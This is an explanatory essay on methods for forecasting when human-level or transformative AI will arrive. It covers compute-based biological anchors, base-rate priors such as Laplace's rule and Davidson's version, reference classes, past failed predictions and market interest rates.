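The three neural network anchors assume an artificial network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra estimated how many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) such a network would have and how many examples it would need to learn from. She didn't know how long each example would have to be, so she used three ranges. The genome anchor is similar, but the network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and each example lasts years.

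| Anchor | Length of each example | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | – | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. All the figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

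### The year someone could pay for it

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. Together these rates increase *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) about 2.5-fold a year.

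The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra extrapolated trends in inputs instead of a trend in capabilities. Her date depends on prices, budgets and algorithms, and it would be the same if AI systems in 2020 had been much better or worse at useful work. Algorithmic progress is a borderline case because researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a model needs to match an old test score, which makes it a measure of ability as well as of computation.

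In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The most important reason was that she had been picturing AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, and now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the rest would follow quickly. She had also underestimated the computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which equals about two and a half years of the growth she had assumed.

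Cotra's dates kept getting earlier. In a later comment, she put her median one or two years after Ryan Greenblatt's, which implies 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than transformative AI. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, a summary of an interview from early 2026, reports that she expects AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s. Cotra, who now works at METR and wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the shift mainly to AI agents improving almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks of a few hours, so the best-known forecast that did not extrapolate a capability trend now relies partly on one.

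### Why long tasks cost more to learn

Cotra calls the length of each example in the table the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience a model needs to learn whether one attempt went well. A model learning to answer true-or-false questions finds out after a sentence, while one learning to run a research project might have to finish the project first. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds. One subjective second is as much material as a person takes in during a second, or three to four words of easy reading.

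AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* connects effective horizon length with METR's time horizon, which is easily confused with it. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model completes, while effective horizon length determines how much training the model needs.

Suppose a model needs a fixed number of attempts to learn a skill, and the computation for each attempt is proportional to its length. Lengthening the attempts from one second to one hour then multiplies the computation needed for training by 3,600. If the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, it will take log₅(3,600), or 5.1, years to grow that much. Lengthening the attempts from one second to a working year of 2,000 hours multiplies the computation needed by 7.2 million, which would take 9.8 years of growth at the same rate.

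Cotra regarded the choice of horizon as the largest uncertainty in her forecast. In the table, the examples are about a thousand times longer with each step up in neural network anchor, and the requirement rises about 300-fold. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a 300-fold increase takes more than six years, so going from the short anchor to the long one, which is two steps, adds more than twelve years.

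### Whether short training is enough

In 2020 Cotra's best guess for the horizon was several subjective hours. She thought transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that a model could learn to do this only by practising whole skills, each of which takes a long time to master. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that companies could train models to do this cheaply. But she no longer thought the first transformative models would need this ability, since a model trained on short tasks might be able to speed up AI research without it.

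The growth of METR's time horizon can't show whether training for longer tasks takes proportionally more compute. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, while effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, according to a 2026 estimate. Companies could therefore have increased training compute in proportion to task length and still had some left for bigger models.

The months-long software projects that Redwood Research studied are more useful evidence. A company could hardly have trained a model on huge numbers of attempts that each lasted months. More likely, a long project with good tests has a short effective horizon because the model learns within minutes whether its last change worked, and skills from short tasks therefore carry over.

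There is less evidence of carry-over to work with slow feedback. The agent that ran Andon Labs' shop neglected strategy, where a mistake may not show for months. METR (2026) also points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration. So a model that scores well on METR's tasks might still be poor at a long project with colleagues and a manager.

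The choice of horizon should therefore depend on how long people wait to learn whether they did the work well. For AI that only has to automate programming, that wait may be minutes. Human-level AI has to do any intellectual task, including some where the wait is years, so the medium and long anchors are still relevant.

### The rate Cotra got wrong

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's assumptions with what happened. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computing, but hadn't accounted for companies running each training job for longer. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

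Over six years, 1.3-fold progress makes algorithms about five times as efficient, and threefold progress makes them about 730 times as efficient. With the smaller errors included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025.)

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot yet work on it directly, as they can on a narrow test. This adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and most of the error came from the study's rate. Astral Codex Ten explains that algorithms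 improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

A rough calculation shows how much the date depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases about nine-billion-fold between 2025 and 2050. If algorithms improve threefold a year and Cotra's other rates stay the same, the same increase takes thirteen years, so the date moves from 2050 to 2038. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the increase takes less than ten years. Crox's corrected rates likewise bring the date in Davidson's model forward to 2030.

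Most critics at the time had attacked other parts of the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the whole calculation irrelevant, but none had done so by early 2026. The blogger nostalgebraist came closer, arguing that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers and noting that Cotra admitted to having done very little research on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had used single values for very uncertain rates. A range of values would have given more weight to early dates. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast made in 2026.

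A single number may not fully explain the later date in the 2020 forecast, though. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 mostly by changing other parts of the model. Other reasonable choices would evidently have given an earlier date in 2020 too.

### How far training has come

Cotra's anchors can be compared with the training of real models. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. AI companies rarely publish this figure for their newest models, so later figures are extrapolations. If the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year since PaLM, as Epoch AI's data suggest, those runs take about 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. Cotra measured training in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year since 2020 makes these runs equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP in that unit.

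The next table gives the year training would reach each anchor, starting from 10³⁰ at the beginning of 2027. The last column assumes growth slows to the rate Cotra and Davidson expected.

| Anchor | At 10.7-fold growth a year | At 3.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Already reached | Already reached |
| Neural network, short | 2028 | 2030 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2032 |
| Neural network, medium | 2031 | 2035 |
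| Neural network, long | 2033 | 2039 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2046 |

Cotra's weights, added up from the smallest requirement, pass 50% at the medium anchor. Her anchors and weights therefore now give a median of about 2031, or 2035 with the slowdown. The medium anchor gives 2045 only if effective compute grows about 1.8-fold a year from 2027, and the long anchor gives 2045 if it grows 2.4-fold a year. Either rate would be a drastic slowdown, but growth in computing power does face limits.

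The starting point matters much less, because a tenfold error moves the dates in the middle column by only a year. A bigger problem is that "equivalent to 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms" may not mean anything definite. Ege Erdil, who has worked on several estimates of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI, thinks researchers understand the idea poorly. Most of the important improvements seem to help only large models, so no single multiplier converts one year's computation into another's.

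Astral Codex Ten considers the short anchor ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the examples it trains on. According to the short anchor, a model trained on short examples becomes transformative at about 10³² FLOP, and by the estimate above nobody has used that much compute to train a model. If growth continues, the anchor can be properly tested around 2028. The lifetime anchor has already been tested, since training passed 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025 without transforming the economy, but Cotra had given it only 5% weight.

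Forecasters who use the same method can still disagree about the date. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Cotra and Kokotajlo both start from computing power, but they spend the first part discussing their disagreements. The second part covers how they both differ from Erdil.

### Erdil's case for twenty years

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil gave a median estimate of around 2045 for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. This milestone requires roughly the same abilities as human-level AI, but the AI must also be cheap and plentiful enough to do all the work.

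In an argument based on revenue, Erdil estimated that employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia kept growing at its recent average rate, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he arrived at a later date. This argument depends on the growth of one industry, and someone can reject it and still accept his argument about evolution.

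The argument about evolution starts from Moravec's paradox. Skills that evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, such as seeing and moving, feel easy to people but are hard to engineer. Arithmetic feels hard because brains never evolved to do it, but it is trivial for machines. Erdil infers that AI's advantage will shrink as it moves on to work that brains are good at. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks like those of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He expected that AI would at first do the remaining tasks no more cheaply or quickly than a person.

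The paradox implies which tasks AI should take over last, but not when. Erdil estimates the year from computing power. If AI needs at least as much computation as the people it replaces, AI work should overtake human work when the world's AI chips perform more operations per second than the world's brains. Eight billion brains, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, total 8 × 10²⁴. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate for twenty years and the world then spends $10 trillion a year on them, they will perform about 10²⁶ operations per second, more than ten times the total for brains.

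Another biological anchor compares the computing power available to run AI, rather than train it, with that of human brains. It depends on growth rates just as much as Cotra's. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, which equals four million brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. Matching eight billion brains takes eleven doublings. The chips would reach that total at the end of 2035 if their computing power doubles every year, or at the end of 2046 if it doubles every two years.

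Erdil's calculation gives a date for full automation, which would come later than human-level AI. A single system that could do any intellectual task would count as human-level even if the world had only enough chips to run a million copies. Someone could therefore accept everything Erdil says about brains and consistently expect human-level AI in the early 2030s and full automation in 2045.

His best evidence that AI is no more productive than people was that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, close to the average income per person worldwide. That figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, although the models had become far better. But competition pushes prices down towards costs, so revenue per chip may be a poor measure of how much useful work the chip does.

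### Old skills and slow feedback

Results since Erdil's essay fit parts of his argument. The speed advantage that METR measured for AI agents is close to his figure. AI has also improved fastest at mathematics and programming, which brains did not evolve to do.

Robots fit the paradox as well. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but fully driverless taxis did not open to the public until 2020. The lag in robotics matters less for the median date than it might seem, because neither remote work nor human-level AI includes manual work.

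Slow feedback explains much of the same evidence, and it fits better where the two explanations disagree. Seeing is among the oldest skills animals have, yet recognising objects in photographs was one of modern AI's first big successes, helped by large collections that people had already labelled. Judging philosophical arguments is a very recent skill, and METR found that models were still worse at it than people. Evolution didn't spend hundreds of millions of years on business strategy either. In all three cases, how easily a computer can check the answer predicts AI's performance better than the age of the skill does.

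The two explanations imply different dates. If evolution's head start is the obstacle, the last skills may have to wait for far more computing power, as Erdil expects. If slow feedback is the obstacle, AI companies could overcome it sooner by finding better ways to score messy work, such as training models to judge it. Erdil's essay came out before most of the agents whose performance could help show which explanation is right, so his twenty-year estimate should be treated as a forecast made in 2025.

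## Using base rates and past failures

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since at least 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. By most definitions, they have not yet succeeded. A forecaster can use the length of this unsuccessful effort to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, without any opinion about brains, missing ideas or computing power.

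The method goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *N* sunrises in a row, the probability of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones.

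Each year counts as one trial, and every trial so far has failed to produce human-level AI. After *n* failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success in the next year.

### From years of failure to a median date

Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year. A more general version lets the forecaster choose that chance, *p*. With one imaginary success and *b* imaginary failures, *p* is 1/(*b* + 1), so *b* = 1/*p* − 1. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). The chance that the next *m* years all fail is

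(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1) × (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2) × … × (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of success within *m* years is therefore *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*). It reaches 50% when *m* equals *b* + *n*, so the median wait is *b* + *n* years.

By the end of 2026, researchers had tried to build human-level AI for 70 years without success, counting from 1956. With Laplace's *p* of 1/2, *b* is 1 and the median wait from then is 71 years. If the count starts in 2012 with the same *p*, there are 14 years of failure and the median wait is 15 years, which gives 2041. With a *p* of 1/300 and a start in 1956, the median wait is 369 years. The table gives the median date for these and some other combinations.

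| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | From 2000 | From 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2097 | 2053 | 2041 |
| 1/10 | 2105 | 2061 | 2049 |
| 1/50 | 2145 | 2101 | 2089 |
| 1/100 | 2195 | 2151 | 2139 |
| 1/300 | 2395 | 2351 | 2339 |

With Laplace's *p*, the median depends almost entirely on the start date. A median in the 2040s or earlier requires a start in 2004 or later, and a lower *p* requires an even later start. With a *p* of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 shortens the median wait of 369 years by only 56 years, because someone who expected a very long search learns little from a few decades of failure.

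Counting failures only from 2012 lets a capability trend influence the estimate, even though the formula contains no measure of capability. The argument for 2012 is that AlexNet, released that year, led many researchers to take deep learning seriously. If nothing before deep learning could have produced human-level AI, the earlier failures are not informative. But people single out 2012 because AI has improved so much since then. Someone who knew only that human-level AI still did not exist would have no reason to prefer 2012 to 1956.

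The rule would also have forecast poorly in the past if it started in 2012. At the end of 2016 it would have given a median of 2021, and at the end of 2020 a median of 2029. Each further year of failure adds a year to the median wait, which is also counted from a year later, so the median date moves two years later. In 2012 the rule would have given a 93% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026.

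### Davidson's lower starting probability

Before building the model of computing power discussed earlier, Tom Davidson tried to repair Laplace's rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI did not yet exist. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is close to human-level AI with a limit on price. He then gives the probability that this person should assign to AGI by each future year.

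The calculation has four inputs. The *first-trial probability* is *p* in the formula above, and the *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count. The *trial definition* fixes what counts as one attempt, such as a year. The *number of virtual successes* is how many imaginary successes the forecaster starts with, and a higher number makes failures lower the estimate more slowly. Suppose a forecaster starts with a chance of 1/100 a year and then sees 100 failures. The estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly uses one, as the formula above does.

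He rejects Laplace's rule mainly because it assigns too high a probability to success on the first trial. The rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year of the Dartmouth workshop and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. This initial optimism keeps the rule's forecasts too high even after decades of failure.

Seventy years of failure are evidence against Laplace's rule. It gave a 1 in 71 chance that AI researchers would still be failing at the end of 2026, whereas a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 81%. A forecaster who gave the two equal weight in 1956 should now give Laplace's rule less than 2%. The version that starts in 2012 does better but still gets only about 8% of the weight. If that version and the 1/300 one are the only two considered, the combined chance of human-level AI by the end of 2049 is about 10%.

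Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability is 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. He also allows a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule cannot include such a chance because it gives zero probability to an endless run of failures. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses an alternative that avoids this problem.

Davidson combined several versions of the calculation and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2100 were 5% and 35%, so even the high one implies a median after 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the 2050 figure as about 11%.

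These figures are priors, which Davidson expected people to update with other evidence. Raising the probability of AGI by 2050 from 11% to 50% requires evidence that is about eight times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. It would be hard for a single argument to provide evidence that strong, but everything that has happened in AI since 2021 might.

### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

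A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so Davidson also tried defining trials by research effort. In one version, each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI counts as a trial. He took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field and 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers. AI then gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. The median wait from the end of 2026 falls from 369 years to about 190, but this assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing at 11% a year for that long, which is hard to imagine.

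In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson compared computing power with research effort using the image-recognition study that Cotra had relied on. Algorithms in that study doubled in efficiency about five and a half times in seven years. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated about five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research. His central estimate from computing power was a 15% chance by 2036, partly because he gave half the weight to a later start.

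Both versions rely on an input trend, because the date now depends on how fast research or computing power grows. Training compute has grown much faster than in Davidson's cautious scenario, where the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million and computing would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020. That run would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had reached 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, as estimated earlier, AI companies completed in six years the trials that the scenario spreads over sixteen.

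Faster growth in computing power means more trials in each future year, but also more failed trials in the past. Even if computing power kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the median at the end of 2026 would be almost ninety years away with Davidson's central first-trial probability and five doublings of computing power per doubling of research. The highest figure in his main results, 28% by 2036, requires trials based on computing power, a high first-trial probability and a start in 2000.

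### Whether "trials" mean anything

An estimate based on past failures to build human-level AI can depend on what counts as one attempt, which is not obvious. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate the problem with a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If the decade is a single trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, or 52%, and it approaches 50% as the trials get shorter. The earthquake record is the same in every case, so the answer shouldn't depend on the length of a trial.

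Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer for any unit of time. Scott Alexander used the same formula, a version of Lindy's Law, to estimate when a new paradigm will arrive. For AI, it gives a median wait of another 70 years if the count starts in 1956, or another 14 if it starts in 2012. Laplace's rule with one-year trials gives almost the same answers, so the choice of unit now matters little.

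In 1956, the choice of trial length would have greatly affected the forecast. Laplace's rule would have given an 83% chance of AGI within ten years if a trial lasted two years, and 99% if it lasted a month. Davidson deals with this by choosing the first-trial probability and the trial length together. For example, a forecaster who thought the chance of success in the first twenty years was 10% could set the first-trial probability to produce that figure, whether a trial lasted a month or a year.

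A more serious objection is that research attempts aren't independent the way rolls of a die are. A year of AI research usually leaves people with better methods, so the chance of success should rise over time.

Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe how much total effort AGI might need, and that his results depend on the inputs rather than on whether the description is literally true. He also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts much lower than in the simple model, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, because someone who doesn't know how many steps are left must allow for only one remaining.

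This is a good answer for the person in isolation, but real forecasters know something about how far AI has come. In 2021, Davidson thought that ignoring this knowledge made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Ignoring it in late 2026 probably makes them too low, since AI is now settling old conjectures and doing months of software work.

### Driverless cars

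A forecaster can also estimate when human-level AI will arrive by looking at how long comparable projects took. These projects form a reference class, and choosing a different class can greatly change the estimated date.

Driverless cars are one of the comparisons that better support a median forecast in the 2030s or 2040s. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while people worked the pedals. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course with nobody on board. The public could first hail a taxi with no driver in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. That was 25 years after the minivan's drive and 15 years after the desert course. If ChatGPT was the equivalent demonstration for human-level AI in 2022, the same delays would mean human-level AI arrives in 2047 or 2037.

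Experience with such delays may have influenced some long forecasts. Karpathy, who in 2025 thought AGI was a decade away, had worked on driverless cars at Tesla for five years.

One case is a weak base rate, and self-driving differs from human-level AI in ways that affect the delay. A car that makes one serious mistake in a thousand trips is useless as a taxi, while an AI could make as many mistakes as a good employee and still count as human-level. Opening a taxi service also takes permits, vehicles and maps, so some of those fifteen or twenty-five years should be left out of the comparison. On the other hand, driving is a single skill, and ChatGPT in 2022 may have been further from human-level AI than the desert vehicles were from self-driving taxis.

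### Ambitious technologies and open conjectures

Davidson considers the most relevant reference class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Adding 75 years to 1956 gives 2031, but this supports an early date only if AI research runs to a schedule. If the chance of success each year were constant and known, forecasters would have learned nothing from the past 70 years, and the median would be another 75 years away, in 2101. If the chance were unknown and 75 years had been the median at the start, the rule above would put the median 145 years away, in 2171.

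The list also leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson tries to correct for this with a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives his first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate for this class is 1/50, and even that gives a median of 2145 when the count starts in 1956.

Two of Davidson's other reference classes set only upper limits on the probability. Technologies that transform work and society have appeared perhaps twice in history, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were also trying to build about ten transformative technologies, and he put the expected number arriving in the following decade below 0.5. Giving each one a high probability would predict implausibly many inventions.

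Better data exist for mathematical conjectures. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated from notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia that half are still open about a century after they are posed. The best-fitting curve has a half-life of 117 years, so about one open conjecture in 170 is solved each year. On that curve, a conjecture that has been open for 70 years is as likely to be solved in the next year as a new one, so a problem of this kind that is open today would have a median solution date of 2143.

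Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been solved. They could not reject a constant 1% chance per year of a conjecture being solved, which gives a half-life of 69 years. But they warn that the number of mathematicians has grown so much that they can't determine the true distribution from the data. Famous conjectures are also unusually hard, because easy ones get solved before they become famous. Using the 1% rate and assuming that the number of mathematicians would keep growing, they gave a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem, a central question about the limits of computation, by 2024. Nobody did, but one miss at 41% is only weak evidence against their estimate.

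Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, began a test of Laplace's rule by listing 206 open conjectures and using the rule to predict how many would be solved. The 90% ranges were 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. These predictions assume that a conjecture's age is the only information needed to estimate its chance of being solved. That assumption looked safer in 2023 than it did by 2026, when AI helped to refute the unit distance conjecture after 80 years and the Jacobian conjecture after 87, two months apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". If more than 24 of Sempere's conjectures are solved within five years, AI will be the likely explanation.

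A change like this weakens the comparison between AI and conjectures. The historical rate shows how quickly people solved hard problems without much help from AI, but at least some of the remaining work on human-level AI will have that help. Davidson already considered conjectures the least informative of his four classes, because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI.

The choice between these classes partly depends on what kind of work remains. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes grind, or progress through money and steady effort, from insight, which requires an unexpected idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out within a reasonable time of the announced date. But mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. If human-level AI mostly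 needs better reliability, driverless cars are the closer comparison, and a date around 2040 is reasonable. If it needs an insight, the conjectures are closer, and their half-lives are too long and uncertain to support any particular decade.

### The record of failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also examined how well people had predicted AI. They started with a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

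Experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

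They had expected poor results. Experts judge well when they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A person who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for feedback and has no earlier cases to learn from.

The data don't support the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of 55 predictions by people whose lifespan could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A later version of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, shows almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how far off they predicted AI to be.

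The group also removed duplicates, survey results and statements that were not about human-level AI, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. The median year by which these forecasters thought human-level AI would be more likely than not was 2037, so more than half of the predictions had not come due by the end of 2026. Public predictions also tended to be about a decade earlier than survey answers from similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. A list of published predictions will therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

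AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* disputes Armstrong and Sotala's inference that people still predict AI in the way they did when they made the failed predictions. Armstrong and Sotala had found that the failed predictions looked like the full set. But if people's habits had never changed, the failed predictions should have shorter time spans. Suppose that in 1990, 2000 and 2010 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012, the ten-year and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year ones from 2000 would have failed, but no thirty-year prediction could have. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore suggests that habits had changed.

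A direct comparison supports their conclusion better. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits for AI, although most were made within twenty years of one another. The six predictions from before 1980 were clearly more optimistic, all giving waits below the overall median of 30 years.

Those six may not represent what researchers believed at the time. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people, and their median estimate was that human-level AI was fifty years away. The survey apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years, so the figure is rough. It implies a date in the early 2020s, which was probably too soon, but much less wrong than the famous promises of the period.

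Lists of famous mistakes have the same bias in a stronger form. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 29 failures from 1950 to 2025, including statements by the car executives Carlos Ghosn and Mark Fields. It leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) study five cases in more depth, including the plans for the Dartmouth workshop. They conclude that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

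### What a failed forecast implies for a later one

A failed forecast shows that human-level AI did not arrive by a certain year. Anyone who uses Laplace's rule or Davidson's version has already counted that year among the failures. Lowering the probability again because someone predicted success counts the same evidence twice.

The failure may still be evidence about the forecaster's method. If people always say "twenty years" whatever happens in AI, their forecasts contain no information about the date. The right response is to ignore them, but this doesn't imply that AI is more than twenty years away. Forecasting the same wait every year can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does will always put the median arrival date the same number of years away.

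A median date can also pass without the forecaster having made a mistake. If a well-calibrated person gave median dates for many different inventions, about half would arrive later than those dates. Shane Legg's statement on Keenable's list gave a most likely year and was explicitly probabilistic, so it is weaker evidence of bad judgement than an unqualified prediction would be.

More recent forecasts have often underestimated progress. Cotra's 2020 forecast underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and Wyeth underestimated how far reasoning models would go. A forecaster who moves a date later because earlier predictions were too optimistic should also consider these cases, though it is hard to say which set deserves more weight. The early optimists had almost no working systems to learn from, while Cotra and Wyeth had plenty.

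Moravec's 1988 prediction of AGI by 2010 assumed that a computer as powerful as a brain would be enough to produce it. By common estimates, machines reached that level, but AGI did not follow. This is strong evidence against any later forecast that makes the same assumption, but much weaker evidence against Cotra's, which included the computation needed for training.

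## Reading a date from interest rates and stock prices

Base rates leave out almost everything people now know about AI. In theory, market prices should reflect that knowledge, because anyone who knows something other investors have missed can make money by trading on it. In a forum post from January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used long-term interest rates to work out whether investors expect transformative AI, and they expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

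The argument is about the *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bond pays 5% a year and investors expect prices to rise by 3% a year, the real rate is about 2%. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The yields on these bonds, meaning the yearly return to someone who holds them to the end, directly measure the real rate.

People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. The prospect of AI can therefore raise rates even if investors disagree about whether it will be wonderful or fatal. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or wipes out humanity, and human-level AI might do neither for many years.

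### The formula

The simplest version of the relation is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption that people expect. The discount rate *ρ* measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and it includes their chance of dying. The last term, *γ*, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from another dollar.

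With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% chance of extinction each year would raise *ρ* to about 6%, and the real rate to 8% even if growth stayed at 2%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used.

A distant date weakens the signal because a bond's yield depends only on the years before it matures. Suppose that at the end of 2026 everyone knew growth would jump from 2% to 30% at the end of 2044. A ten-year bond would mature before the jump and still yield 3%. A 30-year bond would cover eighteen years at 2% and twelve at 30%, an average of 13.2%, so it would yield 14.2%. Comparing bonds of different lengths could therefore, in principle, show when investors expect the jump. At the end of 2022, the ten-year and 30-year real rates in the United States were both 1.6%, which gave no sign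 that investors expected a jump between 2033 and 2052.

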